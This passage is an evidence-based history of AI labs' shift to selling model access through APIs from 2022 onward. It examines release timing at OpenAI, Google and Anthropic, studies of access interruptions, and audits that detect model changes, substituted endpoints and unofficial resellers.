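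Shevlane answers part of the objection by pointing out that structured access doesn't require a monopoly. Several labs can offer similar models, as long as each guards against misuse. He also argues that an API lets a lab take responsibility for how people use its model, and that governments can then regulate the lab, which would be much easier than regulating everyone who had downloaded a copy.

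Competition between labs only partly protects customers from being wrongly refused access. Labs need similar rules to prevent misuse, and AI21 Labs and the Canadian company Cohere did adopt rules much like OpenAI's. But when the rules are similar, a customer whom one lab wrongly refuses may be refused by the others too. Regulation could correct this if governments choose to act.

The reply is better on outside research. Shevlane's *Sharing powerful AI models* gives preventing misuse and enabling safety research as the two aims of structured access. GPT-3's users could see the five most likely next tokens and their probabilities, and could apply to see more. OpenAI later let them retrieve the lists of numbers the model used to represent a text. Academics could apply for lower prices. Shevlane thought labs could do more to support such research.

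Some research still requires the weights. Leahy wanted an open version of GPT-3 so that researchers with little money could study how it worked inside, which he considered necessary for making later models safe. A lab could build tools for studying a model's internals remotely, but a commenter on apc's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, doubted that many labs would. Good research tools are hard to build, and preparing them for outsiders takes more work. Shevlane's reply therefore depends on labs doing something that brings them little revenue and may expose faults in their products.

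### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Selling access through an API is consistent with most of these theories. The following observations would be more informative:

- A lab keeps its weights private after an equally capable model becomes free to download. Preventing misuse is then a weak reason for keeping them, so the lab is more likely to be protecting its sales.
- A lab refuses profitable customers whose misuse would probably never become public. Fear of scandal would not explain this, but a real concern about harm would.
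- Comparable open models take longer to appear when the original cost more to train. This would support the compute moat. If the delay instead depends on when one large company decides to publish, restraint matters more than cost.
- Labs sell API access to models that customers can adapt by prompt, but release the weights of equally expensive models that customers must retrain. This would support the argument from pliability.
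- Companies that earn their money from chips, cloud services or advertising give away more than companies with equally good models that depend on API sales. This would support the theory that free models help sell other products.
- Labs that stop publishing have to pay more to attract researchers. This would show that credit and recruitment had been important reasons to publish.
- Labs withhold their technical methods but share their safety research, even when publishing the methods would cost them no sales. This would suggest that they share Bostrom's concern about a close race.
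- A lab that cited safety problems releases its model soon after a rival does, without having solved them. Competition would then explain the timing better than progress on safety.

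## Why other labs opened their models in 2022 and 2023

At the start of 2022, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than a year, but Google and DeepMind were still publishing papers about language models that outsiders could not use. By October 2023, outsiders could use the main model from each of the ten developers that Bommasani and colleagues scored, including Google.

There are three likely explanations. The GPT-3 API may have shown that people would pay for a general-purpose language model. ChatGPT may have put rivals at a disadvantage if they kept similar systems private. Or companies such as Stability AI and Meta may have made withholding models pointless by letting people download weights.

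Each explanation implies a different order of events. If proof of a market was enough, other labs would have begun selling to developers in 2021, as soon as they had a comparable model. If ChatGPT was the cause, little would have changed before December 2022, and rivals would then have rushed to release chatbots. If downloadable weights were the cause, labs would have opened their image generators first, because a good one became free to download in August 2022.

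### From DALL·E 2 to Bard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–April 2022 | OpenAI lets 200 trusted people try DALL·E 2, then adds 1,000 people a week |
| May 2022 | Meta offers OPT-175B to researchers who apply, and smaller versions to everyone |
| June 2, 2022 | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs publish joint principles for deploying language models |
| July 20, 2022 | OpenAI starts inviting a million people to use DALL·E 2 and charges for extra use |
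| Summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes training its first Claude and does not release it |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion's weights; Google lets small groups try LaMDA |
| September 28, 2022 | OpenAI ends the waiting list for DALL·E 2 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI adds DALL·E to its API; Google starts a limited test of Imagen |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 6, 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
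| February–March 2023 | Meta gives LLaMA to approved researchers, and the weights soon spread online |
| March 14, 2023 | Google opens an API for PaLM to selected developers; Anthropic releases Claude; OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 21, 2023 | Google opens a waiting list for Bard in the US and UK |

### API sellers before ChatGPT

The explanation that labs sold access because the GPT-3 API had proved there was a market fits the smaller companies best. AI21 Labs and Cohere both began selling access to language models in 2021. In 2022, they and OpenAI tried to write down the new practice in their *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment*. The three competitors wanted to reduce accidental harm and prevent malicious use. They also covered working conditions, recommending for example that people who label text for a model be able to refuse a task.

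*Best practices for deploying language models*, which AI21 Labs and two other companies published almost six months before ChatGPT's release, explains that its principles came from the companies' experience of selling access through APIs. The companies hoped the principles would also be useful to developers who published weights or used models only internally, and they expected to revise them significantly. All three already regarded selling supervised access as normal enough to have common standards.

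After about two years of running the API, OpenAI also reported that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most, and that basic safety research had made its models more useful commercially. A lab that wanted to copy OpenAI in mid-2022 therefore had a working example, a list of principles and some evidence about the risks. Google could have sold a language model through its large cloud business, but it did not open the PaLM API until 33 months after OpenAI opened its own.

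One reason may be that the market still looked small to Google. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which his lawyers alleged that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to earn $100 million in revenue before it would commit another $10 billion. If they were right, $100 million was still a target for OpenAI about two years after the API opened. Google had spent about $26 billion, 260 times as much, in 2021 to be the default search engine on browsers and smartphones.

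OpenAI needed revenue and investment more than Google did. It was a startup with few other ways to pay for research, which gave it a reason to sell access early that Google did not have. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes messages that Altman sent Musk in October 2020, after Musk criticized the licensing of GPT-3 to Microsoft. Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft seemed the best source. He added that OpenAI would continue to offer API access "to everyone," although its waiting list lasted another 13 months.

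A jury sided with OpenAI in an advisory verdict, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. The private messages disclosed during the case are still useful evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were thinking.

### Stable Diffusion and the opening of DALL·E 2

OpenAI at first admitted 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2, a rate at which reaching a million would have taken about 19 years. It then began selling credits. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), new users received 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15, or about 13 cents each.

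OpenAI said in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that its prices had let it admit more than a million users. This suggests that running costs, as well as safety concerns, had limited access. The largest increase in access also began in July, a month before Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, although OpenAI may have known that a free competitor was coming.

OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL-E 2 about five weeks after Stable Diffusion became free to download. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported the company's explanation that it had opened the system gradually because of safety concerns. The timing fits both that explanation and pressure from Stability AI. On November 3, OpenAI also offered the generator to developers, as announced in its *DALL·E API now available in public beta*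 (2022). It could use the API business it had spent two years building.

OpenAI's leaders privately discussed Stability AI as a competitor. Heath quotes texts from 2022 in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not doing enough "to really hurt stability." Mira Murati, another senior leader, wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing something out within weeks just because Stability AI was about to release a similar model.

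On October 1, 2022, three days after DALL·E 2 opened to everyone, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He hoped to do this before Stability AI or anyone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from releasing equally powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

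Altman's message to his board is better evidence of motive than a press release, because he wrote it privately and before he knew how events would turn out. It shows that open weights put pressure on OpenAI without persuading its leaders that withholding models was pointless. Altman was considering giving away capabilities that were two years old, partly to hinder competitors, while OpenAI continued to sell access to better models.

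OpenAI had considered openness as a tactic before. In a January 2016 email described by The Verge, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes," but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. OpenAI did not carry out the 2022 plan. When Altman announced plans for an open model in March 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that it would be the company's first since GPT-2.

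### OPT and LLaMA

Downloadable weights are less of an explanation for why labs opened their text models. OPT-175B was about the size of GPT-3, but Meta gave the full version only to researchers who applied, and few of them had the computers to run it. Google's PaLM API came ten months after OPT-175B's release.

LLaMA came too late to have caused Google to open its models. Meta announced it in late February 2023, more than two weeks after Google announced Bard. Someone put the weights online about a week later, less than two weeks before Google opened the PaLM API. Google would hardly have had time to build and test a service in response. LLaMA may still have affected what labs charged or released later that year, after they had opened their models.

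In a study published in February 2023, after the release of both OPT and Stable Diffusion, Solaiman wrote that it was still unclear whether more openness elsewhere would put pressure on companies that had kept their systems closed.

### ChatGPT's quiet launch

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to change the industry. According to a report that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees did not notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

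The GPT-3 API had shown that developers would pay for access to language models, but not that millions of people would use one directly. Even OpenAI's employees, after more than two years of selling language models, badly underestimated how much the public wanted a chatbot. Direct use by the public was a much greater threat to Google's search business than API sales to developers.

Former members of OpenAI's board have since complained that they had no warning of ChatGPT's launch. Helen Toner testified in Musk's case that the board learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis testified that the board expressed "extreme concern" about a release made without telling its members, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*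 (2026). Tasha McCauley listed Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT among the reasons for firing him in 2023.

Toner, McCauley and Zilis were not neutral witnesses. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But all three described the same lack of notice. Their testimony fits the staff's low expectations, since a company expecting a major product launch would have had more reason to tell its directors. It does little to explain why OpenAI launched when it did.

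Musk's lawyers emphasized commercial pressure from Microsoft, which was negotiating its next investment that summer. OpenAI could also have moved quickly because of competition from Stability AI and the spread of similar chatbots inside other labs. It is unclear from the evidence which of these mattered most.

### Google's caution and haste

Google began opening its models slightly before ChatGPT's release, through small public tests of LaMDA and Imagen. These tests are evidence that ChatGPT was not the only reason Google stopped withholding its models, but they gave users little freedom. Eighteen months after announcing LaMDA, Google still had no chatbot that the general public could use.

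Google's leaders defended this caution for several weeks after ChatGPT appeared. At the December staff meeting, Jeff Dean warned about reputational risk in answer to an employee who pointed out that Google had "had LaMDA for a while." Gizmodo reported that Google did not plan to rush its models out. But Dean also said that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products," according to Entrepreneur. Curry (2022) reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* that James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, told a conference the same month that the technology carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges."

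Two months later, Google hurried to announce Bard ahead of a Microsoft event. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reports that on Thursday, February 2, Microsoft invited journalists to an event the following Tuesday, where it planned to present a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and that Google announced Bard on the Monday, less than 24 hours before the event. Only selected testers could use Bard. In a public demonstration, it gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value.

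Google employees were unhappy too. At a staff meeting on March 2, they questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead about the company's plans, after a demonstration that Mollman (2023) described as "demoralizing." On March 21, Google began admitting thousands of people in the US and UK to Bard from a waiting list. Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong." Fortune (2023) reported that 10,000 outside testers and about 80,000 employees had already tried Bard.

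Google went from a small test of LaMDA to a public waiting list for Bard within 16 weeks of ChatGPT's release. It had not solved the problem of false answers, and Bard gave one in Google's own demonstration. Competition therefore explains the timing better than a breakthrough in safety does. Google still took some precautions, testing Bard widely among its staff and limiting public access.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took credit for Google's reaction. Before the Bing launch had much time to affect Google's market, he said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance," a remark Fortune (2025) recalled two years later. He had an obvious interest in presenting Google as reacting to Microsoft, but the dates support at least part of his claim.

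### Testimony in the search case

Google's delay in releasing its AI technology became an issue in the US government's antitrust case over the company's search business. Alba and Nylen (2023) report in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that both sides accepted that Google had been developing the technology before ChatGPT appeared. The two sides disagreed about why the company had not released it.

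Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search at Google, testified that the company had thought a release was "not quite yet responsible" because of false and toxic answers. The Justice Department argued that Google had held back because it feared losing its search monopoly. It said the proof was how quickly Google went from hesitation to an internal "code red" once Microsoft's plans with OpenAI became public. The department needed to show harm to consumers, so it had a legal reason to present the delay as suppressed innovation.

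Google had a legal reason to stress caution. Raghavan also played down what language models could do, saying that people expected magic and that "the magic isn't quite there yet." At about the same time, Pichai was telling investors how excited Google was about AI. Both statements could be true, but each suited its audience.

Another Google executive, Elizabeth Reid, denied that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. She pointed out that Microsoft's announcement also contained errors, and said Google had hesitated because the technology was new and made mistakes. Search Engine Land's Danny Goodwin found this absurd, because Google announced Bard on a Monday, the day before Microsoft's event, with nothing for the public to use. Goodwin's article is openly hostile, and he did not know what Google had planned internally, but Microsoft's errors don't explain the timing of Google's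 announcement.

Fear for the search business explains why Google was slow to offer a chatbot that might answer questions without showing ads. It explains much less about Imagen, because an image generator was no substitute for a search engine. Concerns about misuse and reputation are a more convincing explanation for Google's caution with Imagen. Google also moved slowly when it added generated answers to search. By October 2023 it offered them only in the US, India and Japan, to people who opted in, with a warning about their limitations. Worry about either errors or search revenue could explain this cautious rollout.

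The court later ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. That ruling concerned Google's payments for default placement, so it doesn't settle why the company withheld its chatbot.

In October 2025, Pichai said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" even without ChatGPT, but that the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google, according to NDTV. In April 2026, The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported him saying that Google had chosen to wait because of safety. If his estimate of a few months is right, ChatGPT sped up a decision that Google had nearly made.

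Dean's comment about real products supports him, since Dean made it before Bard was public. But Google had been working on LaMDA for a long time without setting a date for a general release, and a company that could launch within months may still wait years to do it.

### Anthropic's reason for waiting

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, is a useful comparison because it had no search business to protect. In the summer of 2022, the startup had about 50 people and had just trained a chatbot called Claude. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that chief executive Dario Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune but worried about the consequences.

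Amodei later said that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race in which companies would release powerful models without enough safety work. In an interview quoted by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he called the decision to hold Claude back "very commercially expensive." Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

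If Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid starting a race, it lost much of its reason to wait when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its case therefore fits the ChatGPT explanation, though it differs from Google's, because Google had more to lose by withholding its models once ChatGPT was out. Customers were already paying for the GPT-3 API, so proof of a market was evidently not enough to make Anthropic release Claude in 2022.

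Amodei's explanation makes Anthropic look good, and most of the detail comes from interviews he gave later. NDTV presents the delay as the reason Anthropic lost its lead in the market, which fits his account but doesn't prove his motive. Anthropic was also a small company and may have needed several months to prepare a reliable service. Still, it had something to gain by launching first, so the delay is at least some evidence that safety concerns could outweigh sales.

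### Comparing the three explanations

| Explanation | What would have happened first | Events that fit | Events that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 API proved there was a market | Other labs sell to developers from 2021 | AI21 Labs and Cohere sell access; OpenAI adds DALL·E to its API | Google waits until 2023; Anthropic holds Claude back |
| ChatGPT made withholding costly | Rivals hurry out chatbots after November 2022 | Google's "code red" and Bard; the release of Claude | DALL·E 2 opens and Google tests LaMDA before ChatGPT |
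| Open weights made withholding pointless | Closed image generators open, then text models | OpenAI ends DALL·E 2's waiting list and considers an open language model | Google keeps PaLM closed after OPT and announces Bard before LLaMA |

ChatGPT best explains when Google opened its models, and probably when Anthropic did. The GPT-3 API better explains why small companies were already selling access, and it probably helped make ChatGPT possible by giving OpenAI two years of practice in serving models to outsiders. Open weights most clearly affected OpenAI's plans, but there is little sign they changed Google's.

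Another possible cause is that chatbots had become good enough to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had a chatbot by the end of 2022. If Pichai's account is right, at least two of the three companies might have launched in 2023 even if OpenAI had waited. ChatGPT would then have affected the order and speed of the releases more than whether they happened.

These causes are hard to separate because there were so few labs. Three major releases came on the same day, March 14, 2023, and there is no comparison group of similar companies that went through that year without ChatGPT. The cost of running models, the quality of safeguards and the public's tolerance for errors were also changing, and each could have made a release more attractive.

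Later accounts can be wrong about even simple facts. In September 2022, OpenAI dated DALL·E 2's paid beta to June, although it had announced it on July 20. Heath quotes a draft book by Nadella in which Altman demonstrates "ChatGPT powered by GPT-4" at Bill Gates's house in August 2022, but ChatGPT launched that November with an older model. The private messages from 2022 are more reliable on motives because their writers did not yet know what effect ChatGPT would have, but they come from OpenAI. Similar pre-ChatGPT messages from Google's leaders would be a much better test of the Justice Department's theory than anything those leaders said at the trial.

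## What paid access changed for users: usage records, audits and experiments

By the end of March 2023, developers, researchers and the public could use language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the companies could change or withdraw the models these users depended on.

### Developers and the volume of text

Nine months after the API's launch, tens of thousands of developers were building on it and more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That is at most about three applications per hundred developers. Most of the other developers were probably still experimenting or waiting for OpenAI to approve their products.

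One customer, Viable, used GPT-3 to summarize survey answers and support tickets. Another, Algolia, used it to build a search tool for publishers and help desks. After tests on 2.1 million news articles, Algolia reported that it accurately answered complex questions four times as often with GPT-3 as with BERT. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the API, so they are weak evidence about the typical customer. OpenAI also wrote that many developers using the API had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, which is plausible because they could adapt GPT-3 by writing a prompt.

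GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day by then. At Shevlane's rough price of $1 for 10,000 words from the largest model, this would have cost customers:

4,500,000,000 words ÷ 10,000 words per dollar = $450,000 a day

That is about $164 million a year. OpenAI's post doesn't give its income, but the company almost certainly earned much less. The price applied only to the largest model, Davinci. If Davinci had written a tenth of the words and Ada, at one seventy-fifth of the price, had written the rest, the bill would have been about $50,000 a day. Discounts and free trials would have lowered it further, though customers also paid for their prompts, which the word count leaves out. Musk's lawyers alleged that $100 million was still a target for OpenAI in 2022, which would also be hard to reconcile with an income of $164 million in 2021.

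OpenAI (2025) reported that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute by October 2025. At 750 words per 1,000 tokens, that is about as much text each minute as GPT-3 generated per day in March 2021. The comparison is rough because the 2021 figure covers only text the model generated, while the 2025 figure probably includes prompts. The software vendor Panto's blog gives a rate of 15 billion tokens a minute for 2026, which is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own figure.

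Developer counts are harder to compare over time. According to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), Altman reported 2 million weekly developers for 2023 and 4 million who had "built with OpenAI" by 2025. The later figure may include people who tried the API once and left, so the number of active developers did not necessarily double.

### Products for the public

Most people who use AI do so through apps and have never sent a request to an API. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). The two figures do not show which product is more popular, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is not a weekly user in most weeks.

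In October 2025, OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about 200 for every developer who had ever built with its models. The API affects these users partly through other companies' products. For example, the Australian broadcaster ABC tried Algolia's search tool, which used GPT-3, on its news archive. Someone who searched the archive with it would have benefited from GPT-3 without needing an OpenAI account or knowing which model had found the article.

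### When access ended overnight

Usage figures show that people want a service, but not how much worse off they would be without it. Two sudden interruptions let researchers compare the same people with and without access.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and lifted the block about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days before the block began with four after, and used the other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. Experienced developers' overall output did not change, though they completed slightly fewer routine tasks. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on each of the first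 two working days of the block.

The increase among beginners could be because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Their first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasized a finding that developers who belonged to an organization became 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days. The change of emphasis is a reason for caution about results from such a short period.

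*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same block over four months, with 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. It measured output by counting new projects, saved code changes and proposals to add code. By this measure, Italian developers produced 6.4% less when they lost ChatGPT. They also took up fewer new programming languages. In this study, ChatGPT had helped beginners produce more, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

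The longer study is probably the better guide to lasting effects, because software projects take weeks and a few days of activity can be misleading. But over a longer period, something else is more likely to change in one country and not the others. Both studies include developers who never used ChatGPT, so the effect on those who relied on it could have been larger than the average. During the block, developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians turned to software that hides a user's location, which could let them reach ChatGPT anyway.

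The second interruption affected customers everywhere. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic disabled its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US export-control order. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

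*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether Fable 5 helped programmers finish more work. The study followed 297 developers who had used the model in those three days and 8,908 who used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 throughout. It measured how often they merged a proposed code change (accepted it into the project) within seven days. Having Fable 5 raised this rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could have been zero.

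The developers quickly switched models when Fable 5 was suspended. Its share of their labelled code changes fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and Opus 4.8 replaced it for most of the work. They proposed 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 a day during the suspension, counting both labelled and unlabelled changes. After Fable 5 returned, they used it for only 26.9% of their labelled changes.

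Hua's measure could have missed real benefits. Before Fable 5's release, these developers were already merging about 93% of their proposed changes within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, authors merged 95% themselves, so a merge usually means that the author was satisfied, but it isn't evidence that the code was good or that the author saved time. Three days was also too little time for developers to build much around the new model.

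The Italian developers lost a whole service, while Anthropic's customers lost one model and kept another that was nearly as good. This may explain why Bonabi and colleagues found a drop in output and Hua did not. Losing a single model probably matters little for everyday programming if a good substitute is available. But a researcher repeating a published experiment has no substitute, because the experiment depends on the original model.

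### What an API lets researchers study

An API lets researchers run their own tests on a model, which they could not do with Gopher or PaLM when DeepMind and Google announced them.

Many researchers have used commercial language models in their work. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched biomedical abstracts for the names of language models used in the research. They found nine mentions from 2022 and 4,570 from 2025. Commercial models without downloadable weights accounted for 77.7% of all mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, whose names do not identify a particular model version. Some researchers probably used a chatbot website instead of an API, which is not always clear from the abstracts.

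API users can't see the model's weights, its training data, or changes to the software and hardware that run it. Even when nothing has changed, the same request can produce slightly different results, partly because the server processes it together with other customers' requests.

Some APIs reveal a little more by returning log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances that the model assigned to possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried 710 working endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests for a particular model) on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many providers. Only 164, or 23%, returned log probabilities.

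### Changes behind a model's name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Over the same months, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Much of GPT-4's fall in accuracy came from a change in how the model answered rather than a collapse in mathematical ability. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The March version usually did, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version skipped the reasoning, answered in about four characters, and called almost every number composite (not prime). Half of the numbers were composite, so always giving that answer would have scored 50%. The change would have done the same damage to a customer whose product relied on the old behavior.

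OpenAI had labelled the two versions separately, so the study does not show that it secretly changed a fixed model. A later paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), comes closer to showing this. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at an updated model without telling customers, so the name alone does not identify which version a researcher tested.

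Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to look for such changes. Every hour, they sent an endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, with its log probabilities. They then compared the averages from one day with those from the next:

change = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

Random variation makes this number slightly larger than zero even when the model stays the same. The team therefore reported a change only if the number was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. Monitoring one endpoint this way for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

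The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, though about six would be expected if they had changed as often as the average endpoint in the study. The result supports OpenAI's promise to keep the outputs of fixed versions stable, at least for the models the team could monitor.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. A downloaded model file stays the same, but customers who use an open-weight model through a hosting company depend on how that company runs it. The company may install new software, move to different chips, or store the weights less precisely to save money. Chauvin's method cannot show which of these caused a change. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

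### Checking which model answers

A hosting company can also run a different version from the one it advertises, from the start. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked for this at 31 endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves and compare the outputs with those from the endpoints.

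In the main test, Gao and colleagues gave each model the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages to continue and collected about ten answers per passage. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character. They then calculated:

difference = average similarity within the original's answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

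If both groups of answers come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the team calculated how much the result varied between samples from the original model. It also ran the original at two levels of numerical precision and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions.

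Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed in the summer of 2024: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All the endpoints from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.

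A company can fail the test without having cheated or served a worse version of the model. Storing weights less precisely, for example, lowers costs and may hardly affect the answers. The problem for users was that only two of the nine providers had disclosed a practice that could alter the outputs when Gao and colleagues wrote their paper. The test can also miss small differences, so passing it does not prove that the models were identical.

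Each audit cost less than $1, so customers could afford to run their own. But outsiders could compare the endpoints with the original model only because Meta had published its weights. For a model that OpenAI keeps private, the best reference is OpenAI's own API. Outsiders can use that API to test resellers, but they have no independent reference for testing OpenAI itself.

### Excluded countries and unofficial sellers

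Developers in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, cannot use OpenAI's API directly. Some of them buy access from unofficial resellers, as do others who find official prices too high. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these resellers shadow APIs.

The team identified 17 of these shadow APIs and 187 academic papers that had used them. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted. Among 92 projects that used language model APIs, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one shadow API. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the services had closed by the time the team finished its paper.

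Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, using a program trained to recognize models from their answers. Eleven endpoints failed the identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API, but the model sold under that name through the shadow APIs scored only about 37%. A researcher who bought access there could have published a result about a model they had never used.

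The evidence that some of these endpoints were unreliable is strong, but the evidence about which models they ran is weaker. A model can be identified from its answers only with some probability, and a faulty service can also produce bad answers. The researchers chose the three services partly for their popularity and do not apply the failure rate to the other 14.

A newer test costs even less. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices helps identify them. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs the team examined. But a hidden instruction from the reseller can also change the pattern, and a dishonest reseller could recognize the test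 questions and send only those to the real model. The buyer also needs trusted answers from the official API for comparison, and a buyer in an excluded country would have to get them from someone with access.

### Codex and the models retired since

OpenAI's Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex that Thursday, after developers had been using a free test version for more than a year. Willison (2023) called this a "major strategic misstep" because it damaged developers' confidence in OpenAI just as competition was growing.

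*OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in AI Snake Oil, warned that independent researchers would be unable to check published results. It counted 96 computer science papers on a preprint site that mentioned Codex in the abstract. The count probably left out many affected papers, including unfinished ones and those published elsewhere, but some of the 96 may have discussed Codex without using it. OpenAI suggested moving to GPT-3.5, which would have been reasonable advice for some products, although the newer model did worse at some tasks. The switch did not help anyone repeat an experiment, because a different result could have come from either the new model or a mistake in the original paper.

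After the complaints, OpenAI said it would let researchers apply for continued access to Codex through a form. OpenAI decided who qualified, and AI Snake Oil objected that the company had not explained who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or how many people it would admit. Access was only for "a limited period of time," so the program could help someone finish a project but could not guarantee that others could check the work years later.

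Developers have since retired many more models. Wolfrath and colleagues took the 50 models that biomedical papers named most often and compared their retirement dates with the papers' publication dates. In 42% of the 8,931 mentions, the developer had already retired the model or planned to do so within two years of publication. The table gives five examples, with the planned dates as they stood in July 2026.

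| Model | Retirement date | Biomedical papers naming it | Published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | January 4, 2024 | 63 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | September 24, 2025 | 101 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | October 28, 2025 | 172 | 57 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | October 23, 2026 (planned) | 2,466 | 0 |
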